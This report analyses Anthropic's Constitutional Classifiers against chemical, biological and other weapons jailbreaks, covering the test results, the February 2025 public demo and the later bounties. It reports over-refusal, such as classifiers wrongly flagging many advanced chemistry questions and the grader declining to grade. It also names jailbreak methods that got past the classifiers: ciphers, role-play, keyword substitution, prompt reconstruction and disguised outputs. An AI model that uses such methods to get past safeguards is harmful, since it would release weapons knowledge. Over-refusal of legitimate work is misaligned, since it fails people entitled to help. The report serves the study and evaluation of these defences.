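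Sharma and colleagues tested the value of the list with ablations, which remove one component and retrain the classifiers. The gain of over 40% in robustness reported earlier came from one of these experiments. The researchers also removed the three parts of the list one at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no single part mattered most for both the input and output classifiers. Even harmless examples unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening advice, apparently helped the classifiers detect content about chemical weapons.

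The second change was to the thresholds, which had favoured robustness in the prototype. For the chemical-weapons version, the researchers chose thresholds that kept false alarms within fixed limits.

The researchers also used more training data, altered it in more ways, and chose better fine-tuning settings. In separate experiments, classifiers trained on more data or more varied alterations generally caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers included automated red-teaming data in the new CBRN version, but left it out of the chemical-weapons version.

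Finally, the researchers fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This change alone should have weakened the defence, because when Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones consistently caught more attacks. The other changes therefore had to make up for the smaller model.

Anthropic built the new classifiers from a version of Haiku that had learned only to predict text, before any training as an assistant. A finished assistant has already learned what to refuse, and this can conflict with the constitution. For example, it may treat every discussion of explosives as harmful when the classifier is supposed to flag only chemical weapons. Classifiers built from the finished assistant or from a helpful-only version did worse in tests.

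### The automated test

The chemical-weapons version did not go through a bounty before Anthropic published its results. Sharma and colleagues tested it by applying automatically assembled attacks to ten questions about chemical weapons. The attacks combined building blocks from a library, each of which changes a prompt in one way. Some blocks came from published jailbreaks and some from Anthropic's own attacks on prototype systems. Others were general ways of transforming text, such as ciphers, translation and rewording by a language model.

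Combining several changes can garble a question so badly that no model could give a useful answer. A classifier that blocked such a prompt would get credit for stopping an attack that would have failed anyway. The researchers therefore gave each altered prompt to a helpful-only model and kept the prompt only if the answer overlapped enough with the model's answer to the unaltered question.

The researchers had also used some of the building blocks to alter the training data, so a classifier might catch those attacks only because it had been trained on similar ones. To test for this, they built a held-out set of 5,681 attacks from blocks and transformations that were not in the training data. The set included entirely new jailbreaks and some designed to get past classifiers.

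The pass mark was the lower one described earlier, a quarter of the helpful-only score. The final check, whether an answer addressed the original question, would have ruled out some of the padded answers that earned money in 2024.

The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that the classifiers also protect against universal jailbreaks.

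The researchers also tested a simpler alternative, prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a classifier without special training. They tried it with instructions alone, with room to reason before the verdict, and with 32 worked examples in the prompt. All three versions let more attacks through than the small fine-tuned classifiers, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more to run.

Anthropic's post and the paper differ on which attacks the 4.4% refers to. The post says that it comes from 10,000 synthetic prompts, while the paper describes it as performance on held-out attacks, of which there were 5,681. Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma and colleagues report that the system blocked 96.7% of a set of 10,000. That would leave at most 3.3% to succeed, so the 4.4% probably comes from a different set, though the difference is small.

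There are also reasons to think the true figure is somewhat higher. The main test judged whole answers, and an answer that the classifier stopped too late counted as blocked. The separate check described earlier found harmful text in 1.17% of attempts after the cut-off. The researchers also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their "jailbreaking dataset", and they don't mention using separate attacks for the final test. If they used the same attacks for both, the result overstates the classifiers' performance, though probably only a little, because the researchers were adjusting only two numbers.

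The output classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The held-out prompts were new, but the output classifier reads only answers, which may not have looked new. Many of the held-out attacks also lowered the quality of Claude's answers, which may have made those answers look more suspicious. The held-out set therefore shows how well the input classifier handles unfamiliar attacks, but it shows much less about the output classifier.

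### Refusals and computing cost

To measure the effect on ordinary users, Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 conversations from the free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai. Adding the classifiers raised the share that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's post.

The classifiers may still have caused some refusals. They can only add to the refusals that Claude makes by itself, so if both systems handled the same conversations, the classifiers blocked those 19. It is uncertain how well the sample represents the rest of the traffic. Treating the 19 as a random draw gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points.

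The effect on people who ask about chemistry was also larger than the average. In 1,000 chemistry conversations selected from WildChat, Claude alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very hard graduate-level questions.

Sharma and colleagues think a small model doesn't understand advanced chemistry well enough to tell which questions are dangerous. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which supports this explanation. Still, a working chemist would have found the rebuilt system considerably more annoying than one would expect from the 0.38 figure.

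The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. Sharma and colleagues calculated this from Anthropic's prices per token and a sample of 1,000 exchanges, in which the average prompt had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. The input classifier processes the whole prompt and the output classifier the whole answer, so prompts make up about 97% of the tokens they process. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from processing long prompts a second time.

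This is also why the switch to Haiku mattered so much. A classifier as large as Claude would read those prompts at the same price per token as Claude itself, so by this method the prototype's classifiers would have nearly doubled the cost. The 23.7% is an estimate, not a measurement from a running service. It assumes that the service stores and reuses the classifiers' standard instructions, and that the output classifier reads each answer once, when it is complete.

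### Why refusals did not fall from 44% to 0.38%

The prototype's 44% is a total refusal rate, while the 0.38 percentage points is an increase in refusals, and the two figures concern different constitutions. They therefore don't show that Anthropic cut refusals more than a hundredfold.

| System | Constitution | Classifiers built from | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 44% of all traffic |
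| New method, CBRN version | CBRN weapons | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 1.74% |
| New method, chemical-weapons version | Chemical weapons | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 points more than Claude alone |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, and it suggests a drop of about 25-fold, a large improvement. The figure is approximate because Sharma and colleagues call the 1.74% a false-positive rate and don't say whether it includes refusals that Claude would have made anyway. The chemical-weapons version probably refused less partly because its constitution didn't cover biology, which left fewer harmless conversations that it could block by mistake.

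The 86% and 4.4% figures come from the chemical-weapons version of the classifiers, which nobody attacked in the 2024 bounty. The versions are easy to confuse. VentureBeat, for instance, described the CBRN prototype and then gave these figures as if they were results for the same classifiers.

Anthropic's own researchers have added to the confusion. Cunningham and colleagues call the 0.38% a "refusal rate" on production traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post about the same 2026 work, correctly calls it an increase, but then reports an 87% drop from that figure to a later system's 0.05% refusal rate. That comparison has the same two faults, because it compares an increase with a refusal rate and a chemical-weapons system with one for all CBRN weapons.

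### Replaying the bounty prompts

Anthropic says the rebuilt system reached a "similar level of robustness" to the prototype. The most direct evidence comes from the sample of bounty prompts that Sharma and colleagues reran. With the prototype's two classifiers in place, 0.5% of these prompts got a passing answer, and fewer did with the new CBRN version.

Refusal training stopped 86% of the bounty prompts but only 14% of the attacks in the automated test. This is mainly because the researchers had filtered only the automated test, removing attacks that didn't work on a helpful-only model.

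Roughly 16% of the bounty prompts were workable, meaning that they succeeded on a helpful-only model. For these prompts, the results were similar to those of the automated test. Refusal training stopped roughly one in eight of them, compared with one in seven attacks in the automated test. The prototype let about 3% of the workable prompts through, while the chemical-weapons version let through 4.4% of the attacks in the automated test. The models, questions and thresholds for success differed, so the close match may be partly luck. Both tests still indicate that refusal training stopped few workable attacks and that the classifiers stopped nearly all of them.

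Neither test shows how the rebuilt classifiers would fare against people who can adapt. Suppose the prototype is weak against one kind of attack and its replacement against another. The bounty participants practised on the prototype, so their prompts would include many attempts at its weakness and few, if any, at the replacement's. When researchers replay those prompts, the replacement looks excellent. An attacker with access to the replacement would see which attempts failed, try something else and perhaps soon find its weakness.

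Sharma and colleagues concede that the results "may not be fully representative" because the red-teamers had not targeted the new system. The comparison therefore favours the new classifiers over the prototype, which faced prompts written to defeat it.

The replay may understate the gap between refusal training and the classifiers for another reason. Many participants had reworded their questions to get past the input classifier, and lost some of the harmful meaning. Someone facing only refusal training would have had less need to reword and would probably have succeeded with more than 14% of prompts.

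The automated test has the same limitation. Some of its attacks were designed to defeat classifiers, but the set was fixed in advance and didn't change when an attack failed. Cunningham and colleagues later warned that relying only on synthetic tests can lead developers to overfit, improving a system on its test cases but not in general. They recommend regular attacks by people as well. People attacked the rebuilt classifiers in the February 2025 demo, and four entrants got through all eight levels within a week.

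### What Anthropic has not disclosed

The paper names some of the changes but doesn't give the full list, the final thresholds or the amount of training data. Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details to keep the system secure. They also don't break down the fall in refusals from 44% by cause. The ablations measure how much several ingredients contribute to catching attacks, but none of them starts from the prototype and adds one change at a time. Some of the fall in refusals may have come simply from less cautious thresholds.

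It is also unclear whether attacks from the 2024 bounty became training data. The paper describes the training examples as synthetic, and Anthropic described those for the classifiers it deployed in May 2025 the same way. Sharma and colleagues write that they could adapt the classifiers to newly noticed weaknesses "without manual data collection", which suggests that they edited the constitution or the generated data rather than adding real attacks. But a language model can generate synthetic examples in the style of an attack that a person found, so the bounty could have influenced the training data even if no participant's prompt appears in it.

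By 2026, the practice seems to have been different for at least some classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues tested theirs only on exchanges from red-teamers "whose exchanges were never used for classifier training". This implies that Anthropic had trained on exchanges from other red-teamers, though Cunningham and colleagues don't say which rounds those exchanges came from.

If Anthropic trained the new CBRN version on bounty prompts or close imitations of them, that version's better score on the replayed prompts would partly reflect familiarity, and the evidence that it matched the prototype would be even weaker.

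## The February 2025 public demo

On 3 February 2025, the day it announced Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a website and invited the public to jailbreak it. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to stress-test the system under real-world conditions, beyond the tests in the paper, and to use the data to make the method more robust before using it in its products. The demo closed on 10 February. Anthropic added the results to its blog post on 13 February and the winners' names on 18 February. The post describes the demo in much less detail than the paper describes the 2024 bounty.

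### The rules

Participants did not have to apply, and Techzine reported that Claude users could simply visit the site and try. The demo had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Participants tried to get an answer out of Claude and submitted it to an automatic grader. If the answer passed, they moved on to the next question. Anthropic asked them to report successful jailbreaks through a feedback form and to follow its responsible disclosure policy.

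VentureBeat reported on the opening day that Anthropic was challenging people to beat all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak. Participants could also use a different jailbreak for each level, and from the third day Anthropic offered a prize for that too.

The early questions were not necessarily the most dangerous. The first was about safety precautions for people handling a chemical agent. Willison tried it on the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, which answered confidently and added a disclaimer about consulting professionals. Nobody graded that answer, but it suggests that passing level 1 yielded little information that other chatbots would have withheld. A pass did show that the participant could get something past Anthropic's safeguards.

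### Which classifiers the public attacked

Anthropic did not say which classifiers the demo used, only that "our new technique" guarded the model. They were probably the rebuilt chemical-weapons version or a closely related one, because the demo's questions covered the same subject as that version's constitution, and Anthropic launched the demo in the same post that presented the updated system as a practical successor to the prototype.

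This is an inference, however, and Anthropic had several versions to choose from. In its acknowledgements, Anthropic thanks the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI testing companies Haize Labs and Gray Swan for attacking "other prototype versions" of the system. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the demo used the June or the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The demo's thresholds are the most important missing detail, because Anthropic could have made the demo much stricter or more lenient than the paper's system by changing two numbers. If it kept the paper's thresholds, the participants broke a system that raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. If it made the system more sensitive, they broke a stronger one and might have broken the paper's version sooner. Anthropic gave no refusal rate for the demo, so nobody outside the company can check the claim that the public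 faced a less restrictive system than the invited red-teamers did in 2024, though it is very likely true.

Participants apparently had more control over the model than an ordinary chat user, since Anthropic reports that many successful role-play attacks worked through system prompts. Developers who build products on Claude can write these standing instructions, so this access is realistic, though not every user has it.

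### An interface fault, unpaid work and the prizes

VentureBeat reported that on the site's first day, a bug in the interface let people advance through the levels without jailbreaking the model. One of them was Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for attacking new AI models and publishing his prompt templates.

Pliny gave his account in *Jailbreaking AGI*, a December 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast. He said he had passed about four levels with a modified version of an old template when the site stopped showing him new questions. He resubmitted his previous answer, and the site kept accepting it until he reached the closing message. He had recorded his screen and posted the video on X.

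As Pliny remembers it, Anthropic replied that it had fixed an interface bug, that its servers showed no winner yet and that people were welcome to keep trying. Meanwhile, the site had sent him back to the beginning, and he saw no reason to start again.

VentureBeat's report confirms that people reported the fault at the time. The only evidence that Pliny passed the first four levels properly is his own account from ten months later. The fault was in the website, so it isn't evidence against the classifiers. It also doesn't seem to have affected the final count of people who passed level 8. Anthropic counts four and names four winning entries, none of them Pliny's, so it must have left out his run. Anthropic does not say whether it also removed other people's false passes from its counts for the lower levels.

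The demo drew a different complaint because Anthropic at first offered no money. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a Twitter user who objected that the community was doing Anthropic's work "with no reward" so that the company could earn more from closed models. Anthropic had indeed said it would use the demo's data to improve its system.

On 5 February, Anthropic announced a $10,000 prize for the first person to pass all eight levels and a $20,000 prize for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Its post did not explain why it had added the prizes. The timing suggests a response to the criticism, but the company may also have wanted to attract stronger attackers. Anthropic offered nothing for passing only seven levels, and people who started late or doubted they could finish first had little financial reason to try.

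The prizes did not satisfy Pliny, who wanted Anthropic to publish the data. He told Latent Space that the company never did, and he sat out the bounty. He argues that AI companies don't have enough researchers to explore everything a model can do, so they depend on outsiders, who deserve at least to see what they collectively produced. He would accept a delay in publication and doesn't mind a company keeping data from hostile states.

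Publishing all the records would release working jailbreaks and detailed answers about chemical weapons, which the classifiers are supposed to keep from the public. Anthropic could still have released part of them, for example by removing Claude's answers and holding back each attack until its newer classifiers reliably stopped it. Other researchers could then have tested their own defences on the prompts. Anthropic did not address the demand in its post.

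VentureBeat's opening-day report shows that Anthropic had asked from the start for one jailbreak that worked across all eight levels. Still, one of the podcast's hosts also complained that it felt a bit like moving the goalposts when Jan Leike, an Anthropic alignment researcher who had argued with Pliny online, asked for this. Pliny made a better objection when he asked what "one jailbreak" means if an attack runs over several turns and the input changes with every question. Anthropic had to answer that question a few days later, when it judged the winning entries.

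### The four winning entries

For five days, nobody passed all eight levels. On 9 February, Leike announced that one participant had passed them all but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). By the time the demo ended on 10 February, four entrants had passed every level, and Anthropic later judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Either the entrant found this jailbreak near the end, or Anthropic had not yet recognised it as universal when Leike made his announcement.

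Valen Tagliabue won the $10,000 prize for being the first to pass all eight levels. Andres Aldana also passed them all. Anthropic accepted that both had obtained detailed answers to every question, but decided that their jailbreaks did not meet the contest guidelines' criteria for universality. It did not explain in its post which criteria they failed. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes both as using multiple individual jailbreaks.

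At the end of the week, someone with several separate jailbreaks had detailed answers to the same eight questions as someone with a universal one. The universal jailbreak should also work on a ninth question with little extra effort, while the person with separate jailbreaks may have to invent another. Anthropic expects a real weapons project to raise dozens of questions, so it has good reason to treat the two cases differently. But if an attacker needed only those eight answers, the separate jailbreaks would be as dangerous as the universal one.

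Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova entered as a team and won the $20,000 prize for the first universal jailbreak. Anthropic has not said which technique they used, how much they had to adapt it between questions or how long it took. Asanova told HackerOne that the challenge showed how much collaborative testing can achieve, and that testing strategies can evolve as models get smarter. Her published comment does not describe the attack.

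Anthropic classified Hunter Senft-Grupp's entry as borderline because Senft-Grupp had to feed parts of the answer directly to the model to pass the last question, and because some of the other questions required nontrivial changes to the jailbreak.

It matters whether a jailbreak requires users to supply parts of the answer, because the worry about universal jailbreaks is that they could help people without expertise. Someone who already knows those parts learns less from the model's reply, and someone who doesn't know them can't use the method. However, a user might find those parts in another source and get only the rest from the model.

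The other, less clear-cut reason is that almost every strategy needs some adjustment when the question changes, and Anthropic doesn't say how much adjustment turns one jailbreak into two. HackerOne describes a universal jailbreak as one that consistently gets past the defences with "a single input", which, taken literally, would exclude any attack whose wording changes between questions. Anthropic's post uses the looser term "prompting strategies", under which another judge might have counted Senft-Grupp's entry as a second universal jailbreak.

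Anthropic had promised $30,000 but paid $55,000 because it also rewarded the other two successful entrants. Senft-Grupp and Aldana therefore received $25,000 between them, though Anthropic did not publish the split. Anthropic counted Ismailov and Asanova as one participant, so the four winning entries came from five people.

Anthropic says the week's most successful approaches were ciphers and encodings, role-play, replacing harmful keywords with innocent ones, and prompt injection. It does not say which winners used which. According to Anthropic, participants used ciphers and encodings to get around the output classifier, so the input classifier evidently did not always stop the prompts that set up a code. Anthropic later addressed this with the exchange classifier, a single model that Cunningham and colleagues use as the baseline for comparing the compute used by their 2026 system.

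### How many people took part

Anthropic says in a footnote that 13,960 users tried the demo, with more than 800,000 chats and an estimated 10,000 hours or more. Only 339 of them passed the first question. Anthropic reports that these 339 "jailbreakers" sent over 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours on the demo, and HackerOne counts only them as the challenge's participants.

| Stage reached | Number | Share of all users |
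|---|---|---|
| Tried the demo | 13,960 | 100% |
| Passed question 1 | 339 | 2.4% |
| Passed question 7 | 6 | 0.04% |
| Passed question 8 | 4 | 0.03% |
| Did so with a universal jailbreak | 1 | 0.007% |

The figure of six is inferred from a remark that two users had passed question 7 but not question 8. Four of the six people who reached the last question therefore passed it. The other 333 got stuck or gave up on one of questions 2 through 7.

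Anthropic says it used the filter to measure how well the system resisted people with jailbreaking experience. This makes some sense, because the 339 spent an average of about 11 hours each on the demo, while the other 13,600 or so spent less than half an hour. Most of the others were probably curious visitors, and counting them all as red-teamers would make the defence look much stronger than it was.

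But the filter selects people by their results. The 339 would exclude an experienced jailbreaker who worked for 20 hours without passing the first question, but include someone who got lucky once. As an estimate of how often skilled people beat the system, four out of 339 is too high because it leaves out skilled people who never passed the first question, and four out of 13,960 is too low because most of those people had little skill or made little effort.

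The hour estimates have the same problem. The 3,700 hours leave out all work by unsuccessful experts, while the 10,000 hours include a lot of casual use. Anthropic also does not explain how it estimated the hours in this round. By these figures, both the 339 participants and everyone else sent roughly 80 messages an hour, or one every 45 seconds, which is fast for people who read each reply and think about the next attempt. Some participants may have used scripts or sent the same prompt many times, or the method may have missed time spent thinking between messages.

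In his announcement on 9 February, Leike put the collective effort at about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours. These figures are far below the totals for all users, so he too was probably counting only people who had passed a question, although he didn't say so. Anthropic published nearly the same figures after the demo had closed. The final figures may leave out some of the last day's activity, or rounding may hide it, so they are best treated as approximate.

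### The automatic grader

The demo had too many participants for people to check every answer as it came in. As in the 2024 bounty, Anthropic used Claude to judge whether each answer overlapped enough with one from a model without safeguards.

Sharma and colleagues print the instructions for a grader of this type in their paper. Besides counting the rubric's topics, the grader should consider whether the answer uses them in the right context, shows technical understanding and offers concrete steps. It should ignore formatting and examine all parts of the answer equally. It should also consider whether an incomplete answer still makes "significant progress". This is a matter of judgment, so two runs of the grader could plausibly reach different verdicts on a borderline answer. Anthropic did not say whether the demo used the same instructions.

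Because Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid discussing chemical weapons, Claude sometimes refused to grade detailed answers about them. Anthropic checked the records and found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for question 4. Anthropic doesn't explain why the rate was so much higher for question 4. Most of the affected participants ran the grader again, which helped.

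Anthropic then estimated the effect of the errors. About 1% of the refused submissions for question 4 would have passed with a helpful-only grader and extra steps to decode disguised answers. Across the whole demo, 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome on a rerun.

Refusals made up about 1% of all submissions. Even if all of them had concerned question 4, turning 1% of them into passes would change only 0.01% of all outcomes, so nearly all of the 0.26% must have other causes. The grader may have been wrong more often when it refused to grade other questions, or it may have given verdicts that it would have reversed on a second run. Anthropic does not provide a breakdown.

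Pliny remembers the grader as very buggy, with many false positives and false negatives, and compared it to playing skee ball with a broken sensor. His account and Anthropic's figure of 0.26% could both be right, because the figure measures how often a rerun would have changed the outcome. If the grader consistently accepted vague answers that mentioned the right terms, it would accept them again on the rerun, and the error would not show up. A better check would have been for chemists to read a random sample of submissions and compare their verdicts with the grader's, but Anthropic reports no such check for the demo.

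Answers that the grader wrongly passed probably matter little for the four winning entries, since Anthropic examined their jailbreaks itself before announcing the results. Anthropic also regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed question 7 but not question 8, and the number of winners stayed at four. But regrading can't show how far someone would have gone if they wrongly failed question 4 and gave up. A fifth person could therefore have succeeded if the grader had made no errors, though this is unlikely because people could easily resubmit.

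### Why Anthropic considered the demo easier than a real attack

Anthropic says its demo was easier to beat than the same classifiers would be in a real product because participants got instant grades and the classifiers stayed the same all week.

Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough. A person trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out, which takes far more time and skill. A beginner could spend weeks on a procedure before discovering that the model had left out an essential step.

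Real attackers can see when a classifier blocks them, so they can still use trial and error to find prompts that get through. But they aren't told whether the resulting answer is any good. This is a smaller obstacle for experts, who can often judge an answer by reading it, although they also need the model less.

In a real product, Anthropic could also respond during an attack. It says it might watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. During the demo, it deliberately changed nothing, so that participants could search for jailbreaks of one fixed set of classifiers. This let participants keep refining an attack that almost worked.

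The demo's 339 participants sent an average of nearly 900 messages each, and monitoring would probably catch many customers who sent that many prompts about chemical weapons. An attacker could make the search for a jailbreak less conspicuous by spreading it over many accounts. Someone who got a working jailbreak from another person would hardly need to search and might never trigger an alert. How quickly Anthropic responded would then depend on how soon it learned about the jailbreak, which the demo was not designed to test.

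Some features of the demo also made it harder than a real attack. Participants had one week, while a real attacker can take months. They had to pass the levels in order, so a single difficult question could stop them even if the rest of their strategy worked well. A real attacker who got stuck on one step could move on to the next and look for the missing information elsewhere.

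## The 2025 bounties and the exchange classifier

In May 2025, three months after the public demo, Anthropic went back to invited red-teamers with a bounty on an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on CBRN topics, compared with $15,000 in 2024. Anthropic (2025) said in the announcement that it kept the programme invite-only so that it could respond to submissions quickly. Some participants in the 2024 bounty had already started, and experienced newcomers could apply. The programme closed on 18 May.

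On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and moved the participants to a new, open-ended bounty on the classifiers guarding that model. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media or public forums. Anthropic wanted these reports because even unskilled people can copy a published jailbreak.

The Safeguards Report gives a slightly different range of payments, from $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic calculated in the report that the top payment would come to $520 an hour if a skilled red-teamer needed about 50 hours. The report also estimates that the four winning entries in the February demo took 50 hours on average and at least 33 each, so Anthropic may have based its calculation on the demo. Participants in the 2024 bounty had earned about $20 an hour, but that average includes people who found little, while the $520 applies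 only to someone who succeeds.

The programme was still running in March 2026. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a help page, offers up to $35,000 for a novel universal jailbreak that answers a set of biological questions. Participants get free access to the latest model with its live classifiers. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and without Anthropic's permission they may not publish a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it. They also may not reveal the questions or describe the classifiers. These rules are the opposite of what Pliny asked for after the demo, and they leave Anthropic as nearly the only source on the programme's findings.

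### What the classifiers covered at launch

When Claude Opus 4 was released, its classifiers covered only biological weapons, according to a footnote in Anthropic's ASL-3 activation report. Anthropic said there that it was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. The public demo had dealt only with chemical weapons. Someone who got Claude Opus 4 to discuss chemical weapons in its first days had therefore bypassed the model's refusal training but not the classifiers.

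The constitution for these classifiers had three categories: prohibited uses, uses that might be legitimate but were relevant to the threat, and clearly permissible uses. Biologists' ordinary work can overlap with the middle category, so Anthropic set up a vetting process through which organisations could obtain exemptions from some of the blocking. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, earlier Claude models already had similar classifiers, which Anthropic improved for the launch.

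Classifiers protect only the conversations that pass through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers were off on platforms where outside contractors give feedback on the model's answers. Anthropic admitted that an earlier risk report had not considered these platforms, and it raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low. A bounty would not have exposed this gap, because participants attack a service with the classifiers on.

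Before the launch, Anthropic ran automated tests on the release candidate. The company applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions to produce 10,000 attacks, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. Anthropic also replayed attacks from earlier bounty testing that had elicited answers that were at least half-detailed. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of these, while the older system that had withstood the 2024 bounty blocked 93.1%.

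The Safeguards Report acknowledges that the bounty and other red-teaming found several ways to extract the kind of information the classifiers were supposed to block. In most cases the information was much worse than an unguarded model would give, and Anthropic says it found effective remedies for all the vulnerabilities. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the launch posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that the research organisation FAR.AI found a simple universal jailbreak in a six-hour test, compared with 33 hours for the fastest demo winner. This account is second-hand, and FAR.AI may have used a different standard for "universal" than Anthropic did.

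### How Anthropic planned to patch jailbreaks

Anthropic expected people to find more jailbreaks and set up several ways to learn about them. Besides the bounty, it hired firms to watch public forums and black markets, and it ran a second set of classifiers on stored conversations. These can be more accurate than the live classifiers because they don't have to run in real time, but they detect a jailbreak only after Claude has answered.

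Anthropic planned to reinforce the classifiers against newly discovered jailbreaks within days to weeks. According to the Safeguards Report, adjusting existing classifiers often takes one to ten days, while new techniques or changes of architecture take weeks to months.

For the quicker fixes, Anthropic uses a method it calls jailbreak proliferation. A language model writes many variations on a reported attack, and the developers train a new classifier on them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming that Sharma and colleagues reported. It divided the prompts by date, generated variations on the earlier half and trained a classifier on those variations. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another one to two hours, though deploying a new classifier could add days.

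In this experiment, Anthropic turned red-teamers' attacks into synthetic training examples, but it doesn't say that it deployed the resulting classifier.

The result probably overstates how well a patch would hold up. The later attacks came from the same programme as the earlier ones, and many participants presumably kept refining methods they had already tried. A classifier trained on the first half would detect those methods, but attackers who met the patched classifier would look for others. The patch also raised the share of questions wrongly blocked in the biology part of GPQA from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could correct this with more harmless examples from advanced biology.

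Based on these measures, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic assumed that it would hear of such a jailbreak soon after someone published it. It also acknowledged that some attacks would get around this kind of retraining entirely and require a different defence. The pair of separate classifiers turned out to be vulnerable to such attacks.

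### Thirteen high-risk vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues published results from a red-teaming campaign against separate input and output classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7. This system, which they call "last-generation", differed from the one in the January 2025 paper. The input classifier was again based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the output classifier on a smaller internal model. The constitution covered all CBRN weapons, and the researchers set the thresholds so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

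Red-teamers tried to get Claude to answer eight questions and reported how long each attack took to develop. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. They compare systems by the number of these vulnerabilities per thousand queries, since some systems received many more attacks than others. They exclude queries from anyone whose requests the classifiers refused at most 5% of the time, because some people might have joined the programme to use Claude for other things.

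The red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or about one in every 53,000. Four of the 13 produced answers to all eight questions at half detail. By the red-teamers' own estimates, these four took an average of 27 hours to find, so a skilled person could beat this system in less than a working week. In 2024, no report had produced answers to the whole list at that level. The new classifiers were much less restrictive than the prototype, so a weaker result was to be expected.

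This campaign and the May bounty both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and HackerOne, and the top payment in May matches the lower end of the $25,000 to $35,000 range that Cunningham and colleagues give for their campaigns. However, they do not name the May bounty or give dates for the 695,000 queries, so the campaign may have been the May bounty, a larger campaign that included it, or a separate round. The 13 vulnerabilities therefore can't be treated as the results of the May bounty.

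### Two classifiers that each saw half the conversation

The input classifier checked only the prompt and the output classifier checked only the answer, so an attacker could try to make each look harmless on its own.

As a harmless example of the problem, suppose a father tells Claude that in this conversation "the parcel" means his daughter's birthday cake, then asks how to keep it fresh. Claude replies that he should leave the parcel in the fridge and take it out an hour before the guests arrive. Someone who saw only the reply would find it a little odd, but would need to read the prompt to know that it is about a cake.

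Cunningham and colleagues describe two classes of attack that got past the separate classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request through a longer text in harmless-looking pieces and has the model reassemble it. This mainly evades the input classifier. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, such as with coded language or metaphors. Some disguises make no sense without the prompt, but others, such as standard text encodings, can be decoded by anyone who recognises them. Attackers could combine the two classes to evade both classifiers at once.

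Training the output classifier better could help with disguises that anyone can decode. It could do little about disguises that depend on the prompt, because the same sentence may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. A classifier that blocked every such sentence would also block many harmless answers.

### What disguise costs the attacker

A model tends to give worse answers when it also has to disguise them. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice subset of GPQA. They let Claude Opus 4 reason through each question before choosing an answer.

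| Condition | Accuracy on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| No disguise | 74.2% |
| First attack | 32.3% |
| Second attack | 49% |

Each question has four answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Claude did only slightly better than that under the first attack, and kept roughly half of its lead over guessing under the second. Either drop in accuracy would be serious for a beginner with a long project.

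The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers more than the average loss reassured them. If one disguise reduces accuracy much less than another, attackers can probably find a third that reduces it even less. Both attacks split up the request and disguised the output, but neither used a disguise that depended on the prompt. The test therefore did not measure the accuracy loss from the attacks that separate classifiers were least able to catch. It is also uncertain how general the loss is. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which also tests with multiple-choice questions, argues for the conclusion in its title.

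Before the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had tested more directly how much one jailbreak helped in practice. Twenty-four people with a scientific or technical background but no experience in biology had up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists then graded the plans.

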